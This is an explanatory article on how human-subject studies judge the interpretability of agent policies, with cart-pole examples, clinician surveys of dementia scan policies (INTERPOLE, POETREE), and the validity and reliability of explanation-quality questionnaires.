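# Human-subject studies of policy interpretability: what ratings measure and how expertise affects them

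## What is a policy representation, and what does it mean to call one interpretable?

Human-subject studies of policy interpretability are surveys and experiments in which people, sometimes specialists such as doctors, read, rate or use the decision rules of an automated agent. An agent is any program or machine that acts repeatedly in some setting, such as a robot, a game-playing program or software that doses a drug. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state it can encounter. Engineers can write the same policy as a diagram of yes/no questions, a few lines of code or a large table of numbers, and each of these forms is a policy representation. Researchers who propose a new form often claim that people will understand it better than the alternatives. The studies test this claim by recording what people think of each form or what they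 can do with it.

### A pole on a cart

Most policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent by trial and error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, illustrates this with a system that manages type 1 diabetes. At each step, the agent observes a state, which includes the patient's diet, exercise and weight, and chooses an action, the amount of insulin to inject. It then receives a reward, which is positive if blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise, and the patient enters a new state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

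A much simpler task shows what a representation is. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that moves left and right along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the documentation for a common software version of the task, gives the state as four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle in radians and the pole's angular velocity. Positive values mean "to the right", and an angle of zero means upright. There are two actions, push left (0) and push right (1). The agent earns one point for every time step that the pole stands (Vos and Verwer, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The attempt ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen.

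*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) used an evolutionary search to find a very short policy for this task. The policy pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and pushes left otherwise. It does not use the cart's position or speed, but it still scored the maximum of 500 points in the paper's tests.

As a decision tree, the policy has two questions. Is the angle above −0.02? If not, push left. If so, is the angular velocity above −0.30? If not, push left; if so, push right. As a program, it looks like this:

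```
if angle > -0.02 and angular_velocity > -0.30:
    action = 1    # push right
else:
    action = 0    # push left
```

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide gives a sample starting state that can serve as a test: position 0.0123, velocity −0.0099, angle 0.0235, angular velocity 0.0146. The pole leans slightly to the right and is slowly tipping further. In the tree, the angle is above −0.02, so the reader goes on to the question about angular velocity. The angular velocity is above −0.30, so the answer is "push right". In the program, both comparisons are true and the action is 1.

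The policy can also be written as a weighted sum with a threshold. Each of the two comparisons counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, both have a weight of 1, and the policy pushes right if the total exceeds 1.5. The sample state scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy pushes the cart right. This version chooses the same action as the tree in every state.

More often, though, weighted sums use the raw measurements, and they can then behave differently from the tree. *CDT* (2020), a paper on tree-shaped policies, quotes a hand-made rule from a public leaderboard that pushes right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above zero. For the sample state the sum is about 0.085, so this rule also pushes right. But if the pole leans right at an angle of 0.05 and is already swinging back at −0.2, the tree pushes right while the leaderboard rule pushes left, because the sum is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. No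 choice of weights on the raw angle and velocity would make the two policies agree everywhere, because a weighted sum divides the states along a straight line and the tree's boundary has a corner. A researcher who shows people a tree and a weighted sum is therefore often showing them two different behaviours as well as two forms, and a preference for one could come from either difference.

### The other forms

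A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default action at the end. The reader starts at the top and takes the action of the first rule whose conditions hold. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. Much of a list's meaning depends on the order of its rules, which is easy to overlook. Shahnazari and colleagues print a five-rule policy, which they call "completely human-readable", for a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The third rule covers every position above 0.30 and the fourth covers every position below 0.60. Together they cover every position, so the fifth rule never applies.

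A neural network passes the state through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result before the next layer. The standard network that Vos and Verwer use for comparison has two layers of 64 units, or about 4,600 parameters for the cart-pole task. Their decision tree for the same task has only four end points, and they can explain it path by path. For example, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the policy pushes the cart left.

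A reward function describes behaviour less directly than a policy does. It assigns points to states, and training then finds actions that collect them. A reader has to work out which behaviour would earn the most points, a step that a policy written as a tree or a rule list does not require. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), researchers learned a reward function for the cart-pole task as a tree and then trained a policy on it. The tree correctly gave a high reward to small pole angles but had no clear boundary for keeping the cart on the track. In conditions unlike those of the training data, the resulting policy failed to balance the pole while moving along the track.

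Some agents cannot observe the state directly, so they keep a belief, which is a probability for each state they might be in. Suppose a program must decide whether to treat a patient for an infection that no test can confirm. Its belief is the probability that the patient is infected, and its whole policy can be drawn as a line from 0 to 1 with a mark at, say, 0.3. The program waits when its belief is below the mark and treats when it is above. With three possible states, the line becomes a triangle with borders drawn across it. These marks and borders are called decision boundaries, and a drawing of them is a policy representation.

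The way a policy is written out also affects how well a reader can understand it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints the same policy for the car in the valley twice. One version is a single call to a stored function, from which a reader learns nothing. The other "unfolds" the function into three weighted sums, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum.

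### Simulatability

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers call their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls it "an ill-defined concept". The same is true for policies. According to Kohler and colleagues, a claim that a policy is interpretable depends on the definition chosen by whoever makes the claim.

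The most widely supported idea is what Lipton named simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton was considering models that predict or classify and set reinforcement learning aside, but the idea applies easily to policies. Forward simulation of a policy means working out by hand which action it takes in a given state, as in the cart-pole example above.

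Lipton noticed that this idea could refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed to produce a single output. In a neural network the two increase together, because every decision normally uses every weight. A decision in a tree uses only part of the model. A balanced tree with 64 end points contains 63 questions, but any one decision takes only six of them, so a person could easily simulate the tree without understanding it as a whole. Vos and Verwer had this problem with their 29-node tree for a harder cart-pole task, in which the pole starts out hanging down. They concede that the tree may be too large to interpret exactly, though they can still make sense of its parts.

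No policy representation is interpretable by its form alone. Lipton argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The limit on size depends on what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through the model, which he leaves open.

Policies pose a further difficulty because, unlike models that make one-off predictions, they act repeatedly, and each action changes the next state. A perfect cart-pole attempt consists of 500 pushes, and a person who can compute every one of them might still not foresee that the cart will drift toward the edge. Gyevnar and Towers argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so the ability to predict the next one may reveal little about the overall strategy.

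### Opinions and performance

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of testing interpretability into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the task that requires no special training. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of nodes in a tree, without involving people.

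Stand-ins are inexpensive, but researchers have to show that they track human understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown this. The choice of stand-in can also decide the result. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 small policies and measured how long a computer took to run each one and how much memory it used. Trees came out as more interpretable than neural networks when judged by running time, but networks sometimes beat trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by memory. Kohler and colleagues defend the two measures partly on the grounds that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, so the case for their method still depends in part on studies with people.

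Human-subject studies can also differ in what they measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of human-grounded tests include a forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations, and forward simulation, in which they predict the model's output. Only forward simulation has right and wrong answers, because the predictions can be checked against what the model actually outputs.

The later sections rely on the difference between perceived interpretability and task-based measures. Perceived interpretability is how understandable a person says a policy is, whether in a rating, a ranking or a choice. A task-based measure scores what the person can do with the policy, such as predicting its next action or finding the change in the state that would make it act differently. For the cart-pole tree, a researcher could ask people how far they agree that its logic is easy to follow, or give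 them an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.2 and ask which way the cart goes. Silva and colleagues used both kinds of measure with the same participants, who traced policies by hand and then rated them.

Even a policy this small can be simple on paper and still be described wrongly. Shahnazari and colleagues call their rule "fully transparent", but they write that it pushes right when the angular velocity is positive. The printed threshold is −0.30, so the rule also pushes right at −0.2, where anyone relying on the description would predict a push to the left. The slip is small and doesn't show how often other readers would make it, but it was made by the people who know the policy best.

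Gyevnar and Towers argue that self-reports reveal users' opinions but cannot establish whether an explanation serves its purpose. They would still ask for opinions, because these matter for whether people will adopt a system and because a user who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who never saw an explanation. Task scores also have weaknesses. In the cart-pole task, for example, a person who guesses will be right about half the time.

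### Why such studies are rare

The case for asking people is strongest in fields like medicine, where someone has to check a policy before patients depend on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are most useful where nobody can list in advance everything a system must get right, because a person who follows its reasoning may notice what the tests left out. Node counts alone cannot show whether people do follow the reasoning.

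Most researchers don't say what they mean by an interpretable policy. Gyevnar and Towers write that work on explaining reinforcement learning "routinely does not consult humans", and the studies that do tend to rely on self-reports. The paper by Shahnazari and colleagues is typical. Its results table has an interpretability column, with "yes" for each rule-based policy, followed by the number of rules and conditions in brackets, and "no" for each neural network.

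The main obstacle to human-subject studies is the time and money they take. Kohler and colleagues mention the time, the variety of participants needed and the ethical requirements. An ethics board usually has to approve an experiment on people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim note that getting the approval and running the experiment may take more time and money than a machine learning researcher has. Studies that need experts are harder to run, because experts are few and busy and their time is expensive. Members of the public cost less and are available in larger numbers, but they cannot judge whether a treatment policy makes medical sense. For studies that need experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using a simpler or partial version of the task, so that the session is shorter and more experts are willing to take part.

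## What happens when experts are asked which representation of a policy they prefer?

In two linked surveys, doctors compared ways of representing one medical decision, whether to order a brain scan for a patient with suspected dementia. In the earlier survey, seven of nine clinicians preferred a map of beliefs with a decision boundary drawn on it over a table of rewards. In the later survey, all five physicians preferred a decision tree to a map of the same type.

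The policies in both surveys describe what doctors do. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) introduced INTERPOLE, a method that takes records of past decisions and infers a policy that would have produced them. They applied it to 1,626 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research study. Most had three consecutive visits, and at each visit the doctor decided whether to order a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. A hospital could use a readable version of the policy to look for weak spots in its own practice. Hüyük and colleagues used theirs to estimate, for example, that about 6.5% of the patients were diagnosed later than they should have been.

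### The belief triangle

INTERPOLE assumes that a patient is in one of three states: normal, mild cognitive impairment (a decline that falls short of dementia) or dementia. The doctor's belief is therefore three probabilities. Because they add up to 1, the belief can be drawn as a dot in a triangle whose corners each stand for one state. The closer the dot is to a corner, the more probable the doctor thinks that state is. A dot on a corner means that the doctor is certain of that state, and a dot in the centre means that the doctor thinks all three are equally likely.

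Every test result moves the dot. Suppose the doctor's belief is 50% normal, 40% impaired and 10% dementia, and a scan then finds a small hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The doctor expects this finding in 20% of normal patients, 50% of impaired ones and 80% of those with dementia. Multiplying each belief by the matching percentage gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new belief: 26% normal, 53% impaired and 21% dementia. The dot has moved away from the "normal" corner toward the "impaired" one. The dots from successive visits, joined in order, form a belief trajectory. INTERPOLE uses the records to estimate the percentages of patients in whom the doctor expects each finding, along with the chance that a patient's state changes between visits. The expected percentages are meant to capture how the doctor interprets a result,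 which may differ from what the result implies.

With three states, the policy is a straight border across the triangle. INTERPOLE assigns each action a point, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest to the current belief, so the border runs halfway between the points. Hüyük and colleagues give a simulated example with only two states, healthy and diseased, in which the belief is a single number, the probability of disease. The point for "keep testing" is at 0.5 and the point for "diagnose the disease" is at 1.3, above the maximum probability of 1, so the border is at (0.5 + 1.3) / 2 = 0.9. The simulated doctors therefore keep testing until they are 90% confident. The test is wrong 40% of the time, so each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a doctor who starts at even odds needs six positive results in a row to cross the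 border.

### Nine clinicians and two questions

The nine clinicians came from four countries. Each first saw a short presentation on the dementia data, rewards, beliefs and the triangle, and the two ways of representing a policy. Hüyük and colleagues told them nothing about the paper or which method was new. The clinicians then answered two multiple-choice questions.

The question about patient histories opened with a hypothesis about one patient, that the impairment "only became apparent after the first MRI was ordered". The clinicians had to say which of three representations "most readily expresses this hypothesis" and rank them from most to least accessible. Representation A gave only the most recent measurements. Representation B was a table of all the measurements from five visits over two years. Representation C was the belief trajectory, with a note at each dot on whether the doctor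 had ordered a scan and what it found.

All nine clinicians ranked the belief trajectory (C) first. Seven gave the full order C, B, A, and the other two named only C. However, the table could have been better. It put the patient's final score on a dementia scale, 3.0, in the same category as the four lower scores before it, "questionable impairment", so its categories showed no change over two years. Representation A labelled the same 3.0 "very mild dementia".

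The question about policies had the same form. Its hypothesis was that the more "normal" a patient appears, the less likely the doctor is to order an MRI. Option B was the triangle with a decision boundary, and the regions on either side carried the labels "An MRI is more likely to be ordered" and "An MRI is less likely to be ordered". Option A was this table of rewards:

| State | Reward of ordering an MRI | Reward of not ordering an MRI |
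|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.149 | −0.128 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.475 | −0.115 |
| Dementia | 0.037 | −0.096 |

Seven clinicians chose the boundary and two chose the rewards. The rewards were probably less popular because checking the hypothesis against them requires subtracting one column from the other in each row. Not ordering a scan has the higher reward for a normal patient, by 0.021, while ordering one has the higher reward for an impaired patient, by 0.590, and for a patient with dementia, by 0.133. On the triangle, the reader only has to see which side of the line the "normal" corner is on. But the subtraction also shows that a scan brings a much larger immediate reward for an impaired patient than for one who already has dementia, which the two labelled regions don't show.

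Both questions gave the clinicians a conclusion and asked which form expressed it best. This wording may favour the form the researchers had in mind. Neither question required the clinicians to work out the policy from the triangle or the table.

### What the clinicians added

Hüyük and colleagues print the individual answers, including comments from six of the nine clinicians, which are more mixed than the counts. One clinician found the triangle "initially more confusing than not", though an example helped, and could not tell how the positions of the dots had been calculated. Another asked where the boundary came from and whether it always had to be parallel to a side of the triangle. (It doesn't, because the points for the actions can be anywhere.) A clinician who chose the triangle both times did not know how to read the scale along its sides, and thought that doctors would be more familiar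 with the table of measurements, which looks like an electronic health record, and with the table of rewards. Another chose the triangle because they always prefer pictures to tables, a reason that has little to do with this policy.

One clinician chose the belief trajectory as the best expression of the hypothesis but called the hypothesis false. In this clinician's view, the impairment became apparent when the dementia score reached 3.0 at month 24, a year after the first scan, and a slight worsening had probably prompted that scan. The clinician also pointed out that international guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of cognitive impairment, such as those that need surgery, and that a review of the evidence had found MRI too inaccurate as an additional test for the early diagnosis of dementia. The triangle has no corner for those other causes, so it could not show whether the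 doctors in the records were ordering scans to exclude them.

This answer rightly counts as a vote for belief trajectories, because the clinician was asked which picture conveyed an idea most readily. The clinician added, "I really like the triangles". But the answer also shows that a representation can make a claim about a patient very clear to a doctor who can see that the claim is wrong, and a reader who sees only the totals might confuse clarity with correctness.

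Another clinician called the belief trajectory the clearest illustration and also the one that conveys "the least actual data". This clinician had two medical objections to the triangle. Cognitive function is a continuum, so "normal", "impaired" and "dementia" are points on it rather than separate states. One side of the triangle also joins "normal" directly to "dementia", although patients usually pass through impairment first. In the other question, the clinician still chose the decision boundary, but noted that it leaves out how much a doctor would learn from the scan.

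The two clinicians who preferred the rewards left no comments, so their reasons are unknown.

### Five physicians and a decision tree

Mihaela van der Schaar co-wrote both the INTERPOLE paper and its successor, *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022). *POETREE* objected that a boundary drawn on beliefs leaves it unclear how a doctor gets from a test result to a decision. Its method learns a policy from the same dementia records and writes it as a decision tree that branches on measurements.

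An ordinary tree would use only the current visit, but doctors also consider the past. POETREE therefore keeps a summary of the patient's history, which is eight numbers long in the dementia task, and updates it at each visit. Before printing a tree, Pace and colleagues absorb these numbers into the thresholds, so the reader sees only medical questions, but the tree can change from one visit to the next. They also simplify the tree by keeping only the most heavily weighted measurement in each question and cutting off branches that few patients reach. This lowers accuracy slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.62 at predicting which visits led to a scan, and the simplified one scored 0.59.

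Three typical patients show how the tree works. Patient A has a normal dementia score and an average hippocampus, and the policy orders no further scans unless signs of impairment appear. Patient B has a small hippocampus and a questionable score, so the policy orders another scan to track the disease's progress. Patient C has severe dementia at the first visit. A scan would add nothing, and the policy doesn't order one.

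Pace and colleagues surveyed five practising physicians from the UK's National Health Service, at different levels of seniority. A short presentation introduced the dementia data and three forms of policy: a decision tree, INTERPOLE's decision boundaries and a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past forward from visit to visit. The physicians did not know which of the methods Pace and colleagues were proposing. They scored each model out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. Pace and colleagues do not give the exact wording of the question or explain what the ends of the scale meant.

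All five physicians put the forms in the same order, according to Pace and colleagues, with the decision tree first, the decision boundaries next and the network last. The scores also cover three other tree designs, which differ in how they use earlier visits:

| Form of the policy | How it uses earlier visits | Score out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | Ignores them | 9.3 |
| POETREE | One tree both summarises the past and chooses the action | 8.3 |
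| INTERPOLE's decision boundaries | Updates a belief | 7.3 |
| Two trees | One tree summarises the past, the other chooses the action | 6.3 |
| Network and tree | A network summarises the past, a tree chooses the action | 5.0 |
| Recurrent neural network | The network does both | 0.3 |

Experts gave the top rating to the ordinary tree, which barely describes what the doctors do. It scored 0.53 at predicting which visits led to a scan, hardly better than guessing, and Pace and colleagues themselves call it "overly-simplistic". The rating measures only how easy the tree is to follow, and a physician can follow such a tree perfectly while learning very little about how doctors order scans.

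Two of the four designs that contain a tree scored lower than INTERPOLE, so the physicians did not always prefer trees to boundaries. They gave a design a lower score when a separate component stood between the patient's history and the decision, and a still lower score when that component was a network.

The network scored 0.3 partly because of how Pace and colleagues displayed it. The physicians saw a table of the observations, the action and the network's internal summary of the past for each visit. The summary was a row of eight numbers, such as +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.0, which no doctor could interpret. POETREE also relies on eight such numbers, but its readers saw them only after they had been converted into thresholds on medical measurements. A plainer display of the network might have scored higher, though probably not by enough to change the order.

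The averages of 9.3, 8.3, 7.3, 6.3 and 0.3 cannot come from five whole-number scores, because the average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2. Either some physicians gave half marks or not all five scored every model. Pace and colleagues do not say which, but they acknowledge that more participants would make the result more reliable.

### Reasons for preferring the tree

Pace and colleagues summarise the physicians' comments without saying who made them or how many agreed. The main reason given for favouring the tree was that it resembles a flow chart. The physicians described this as closest to how they approach care, eliminating possible diagnoses, treatments or tests step by step. Many clinical guidelines take the same form, including a published one for Alzheimer's disease that the paper reproduces, so familiarity may account for some of the preference. One of the five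 physicians helped turn that guideline into a tree, which Pace and colleagues used as a starting point for training one version of their model. They don't say whether the physician did this before or after the survey.

The physicians also liked how POETREE represents the value of a test or treatment. It predicts the patient's condition at the next visit, so a reader can see what the doctor expected to happen. The physicians thought reward functions and belief updates were less faithful to medical reasoning.

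The physicians' criticisms of the triangle repeat those in the INTERPOLE clinicians' comments. They said that patients are on a continuum, that the triangle hides the usual progression from normal to impaired to dementia, and that it was unclear how a measurement turns into a position in the triangle. They also raised a new problem, that a belief over many or overlapping conditions is hard to draw. They found POETREE's summary of the patient's history hard to interpret, particularly in the more complex versions.

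### Why the boundaries won one survey and lost the other

The results of the two surveys are consistent. The INTERPOLE clinicians preferred boundaries to rewards, and the POETREE physicians preferred trees to boundaries and boundaries to a network. A doctor who likes trees best and boundaries second could have given the majority answer in both surveys. The INTERPOLE survey did not include a tree, so its results cannot show whether any of the clinicians would have preferred one.

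Hüyük and colleagues note in their appendix that clinical guidelines often take the form of decision trees, and they give an example in which a tree and a belief model express the same policy. They argue for the belief model because guidelines leave terms like "significant risk" undefined, while INTERPOLE can estimate from the records how high the risk has to be before doctors act. That is a real advantage, but the survey did not ask clinicians to weigh it against the familiarity of a flow chart, although it easily could have.

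The two surveys also differed in other ways. Pace and colleagues say they followed the INTERPOLE survey's procedure, but one group of doctors picked the form that best expressed a given statement, while the other scored how well they understood a decision process. The five physicians also saw a map from a new run of INTERPOLE that fitted the records less well. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same scanning task, lists INTERPOLE's score at predicting scans as 0.60 in the original paper and 0.44, which is worse than guessing, in the POETREE paper.

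The tree and the map also differ in the care they recommend. Under the tree, Patient C, who already has dementia, gets no scan, in line with the published guideline. Pace and colleagues point out that INTERPOLE cannot represent this drop in scanning after a diagnosis, because its boundary splits the triangle into only two regions, one with more scans and one with fewer. The doctors' behaviour would require few scans at the "normal" corner, many at "impaired" and few again at "dementia". A physician might therefore have preferred the tree because it recommended better care. As with the tree and the weighted sum for the cart-pole task, the preference could be for the form or for the behaviour.

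Neither paper reports testing whether clinicians could use any of the forms to predict a decision or find a mistake. Such a test could have asked physicians to predict the tree's decision for Patient C and counted how many correctly answered no scan. The surveys recorded only which form the clinicians preferred and, for POETREE, how well they felt they understood it. Both results are therefore about perceived interpretability alone.

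### Later clinical papers

Deuschel and colleagues could have repeated the survey with their own policy representation. Their method uses a neural network to produce new weights at each visit from the patient's history, and the decision is a weighted sum of the current measurements. It scored 0.72 at predicting scans, compared with 0.62 for POETREE and 0.66 for a standard weighted sum that ignored the patient's history. They criticise INTERPOLE for not explaining how beliefs relate to observations, and POETREE for needing so much simplification before anyone can read it.

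They write that people should be able to intuitively understand a recovered policy, but the body of their paper reports no survey of clinicians. Their evidence is about whether the weights are right. It consists of how well the method predicts decisions, an analysis of particular groups of patients, and a simulation in which the method had to recover known weights. It remains an open question whether doctors find a list of weights that changes at each visit easier or harder to follow than a tree.

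Other recent papers argue that a model is interpretable because of its form. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) compares ways of condensing a patient's past and calls hand-made summaries "arguably more interpretable" than learned ones, because they show explicitly how the past affects the current decision. The POETREE physicians' trouble with the learned history summary supports this view. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) makes the stronger claim that checking a tree against clinical reasoning is "straightforward for clinicians", since they don't need to understand the modelling that produced it. The five POETREE physicians would probably agree that a tree is easy to read, but checking one against clinical reasoning is harder, and neither survey asked anyone to do it.

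## What do questionnaires about explanation quality measure?

The POETREE physicians gave each policy a single score out of ten for how well they could understand it. A questionnaire splits this judgment into several statements, called Likert items, and people rate their agreement with each, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher then adds up or averages the answers. The best-known questionnaires ask about explanations from AI systems in general, such as a sentence on why a program rejected a loan application. Researchers who work on policies tend to borrow them.

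### What the items are about

People answer the eight items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale after using a system. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, but their items also cover detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trust. They wrote a separate goodness checklist of seven yes/no questions for researchers who did not build the system and who judge the explanation on its own. According to XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, an online guide to it, a good explanation is accurate. Users often cannot judge its accuracy. Someone who read Shahnazari and colleagues' mistaken description of their cart-pole rule could find it clear, complete and satisfying, while a judge who compared it with the printed thresholds would see the mistake.

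In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) modelled their ten-item System Causability Scale on the System Usability Scale, John Brooke's quick 1986 test of whether people find a product easy to use. They use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps a user understand causes. One item is "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", but another, "I could change the level of detail on demand", is about on-screen controls. A decision tree printed on paper has no controls, so it would lose points on that item however clear it was.

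The longest of these questionnaires has 30 items, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Silva, Schrum and colleagues published it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They wanted a questionnaire for untrained people and considered the satisfaction scale unsuitable, although Hoffman and colleagues had designed that scale for users.

Two newer scales have a narrower or wider focus. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, offer 18 items about a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation with a chatbot. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, offer six items on how well people feel they can predict a system. Sample items show how many different qualities these questionnaires cover:

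| Quality | Sample item | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | "I understood the agent's reasoning" | Silva and colleagues |
| Perceived predictability | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" | Schuff and colleagues |
| Satisfaction | "The experience was satisfying" | XEQ |
| Usefulness | "The explanations were useful" | Silva and colleagues |
| Trust | "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" | XEQ |
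| Ease of use | "I thought the system was easy to use" | System Usability Scale |
| Visual appeal (closest item) | "The presentation of the experience was appropriate for my requirements" | XEQ |

None of these questionnaires has an item purely about appearance, but appearance can affect the answers to other items. One clinician in the INTERPOLE study chose the triangle because they always prefer pictures to tables. Schuff and colleagues showed people the same word-importance numbers as a coloured heatmap or as bars, and people felt better able to predict what a program would do when they saw the heatmap.

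A total score does not distinguish between qualities such as trust and understanding. A doctor who fully understands a treatment policy but distrusts it can produce the same total as one who trusts it but cannot understand it. Subscales help only if they separate these qualities, and some do not. The XEQ scale, for example, has four subscales: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. The learning subscale combines an item about building trust with items on whether the information was clear and whether the person now understands the system better.

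### Content validity

Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the quality that the researcher wants to measure. The usual check is to ask experts whether each item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio, a formula from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, turns their answers into a number:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if they all do, 0 if half do and −1 if none do.

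Hoffman and colleagues put nine draft items to 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, but they counted "useful" answers along with "essential" ones, which makes a high ratio of agreement much easier to reach. If 20 of the 35 call an item essential and another 10 call it useful, Lawshe's ratio is (20 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.14, while the looser count gives (30 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.71. Even with the looser count, the average ratio among people with PhDs was 0.43, below the cut-off of 0.50 they cite. Among computer scientists it was 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues judged this reasonably high agreement for a sample of that size and dropped only one item, about irrelevant details, which many people had found confusing.

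Under the stricter count, an item that looks harmless can be removed. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the System Causability Scale and showed it to 15 experts. Nine items scored at least 0.55. The tenth, "I think that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly", scored 0.08, and they removed it. A doctor rating a policy may have no basis for answering this item, because it requires a guess about other people. The questionnaire by Silva and colleagues includes the same sentence and five other items about what "most people" could do.

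For the XEQ scale, 13 experts rated the relevance of 32 items, and Wijekoon and colleagues kept the 18 that more than three quarters of the experts considered relevant. All 13 agreed on only four of them. Schuff and colleagues started with 60 items and had six experts review them. They then asked 25 online workers to paraphrase the remaining items, which showed where people misread a statement. This check is useful for any questionnaire about policies, since a doctor and a programmer may interpret "the system's decisions" differently.

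These scales also share much of their content. Of the 40 items in the first XEQ pool, 33 came from Hoffman and colleagues' instruments and the System Causability Scale, and Silva and colleagues drew on the same sources. Two of these questionnaires may therefore give similar results partly because they contain similar items.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is the consistency of a measure across items, occasions or raters. For consistency across items, researchers nearly always report Cronbach's alpha:

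α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who give one item a high score also give the others high scores, the totals vary more and alpha rises toward 1. Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.7.

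Suppose four people rate the cart-pole decision tree on whether it is clear, satisfying and useful:

| Person | Clear | Satisfying | Useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 13.25 |

The item variances add up to 4.75, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.75 / 13.25) = 0.96, which is excellent by the usual standard. Suppose we then ask the same people which way the tree pushes the cart when the angle is 0.05 and the angular velocity is −0.2. The correct answer is "right". If A and B say "left" while C and D say "right", the people who found the tree clearest misread it. Alpha is still 0.96 because it is calculated only from their ratings.

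A high alpha therefore shows that the items correlate, but this could be because they all measure understanding or because they all measure how much people like the tree. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Three items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of about 0.56, and thirty such items have an alpha of about 0.93. Repeating a statement in slightly different words also raises alpha, without measuring anything new.

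Most published alpha values are high. Alpha was 0.86 for the satisfaction scale and 0.956 for XEQ. The predictability scale reached 0.961 with an invented program that sorted shapes and 0.874 with a working text classifier. Holzinger and colleagues reported no alpha for the System Causability Scale, and Attanasio and Mortezapour left testing the reliability of their Italian version to later studies. Only Wijekoon and colleagues tested consistency over time. They had 35 people repeat the questionnaire after four weeks, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76.

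Alpha also does not show that the items measure a single quality. Schuff and colleagues gave their participants an existing trust scale, which had an alpha of 0.78. Its omega hierarchical, which estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from one factor common to all the items, was only 0.10, compared with 0.71 for their own scale. XEQ divides its items into four dimensions, but an analysis of which items rise and fall together found one dominant factor. A low score for "learning" may therefore reflect a generally bad experience more than a failure to learn.

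Researchers often give reliability too much weight. A 2017 review, described in the online textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests*, found that they frequently offer it as their only evidence that a measure is valid.

### Telling good explanations from bad ones

A scale that measures explanation quality should give good explanations higher scores than bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues call this discriminant validity, as do Wijekoon and colleagues, but psychologists more often use that term for a scale's ability to measure something different from other scales. Schuff and colleagues use a clearer name, "known-groups validity", for the comparison of good and bad cases.

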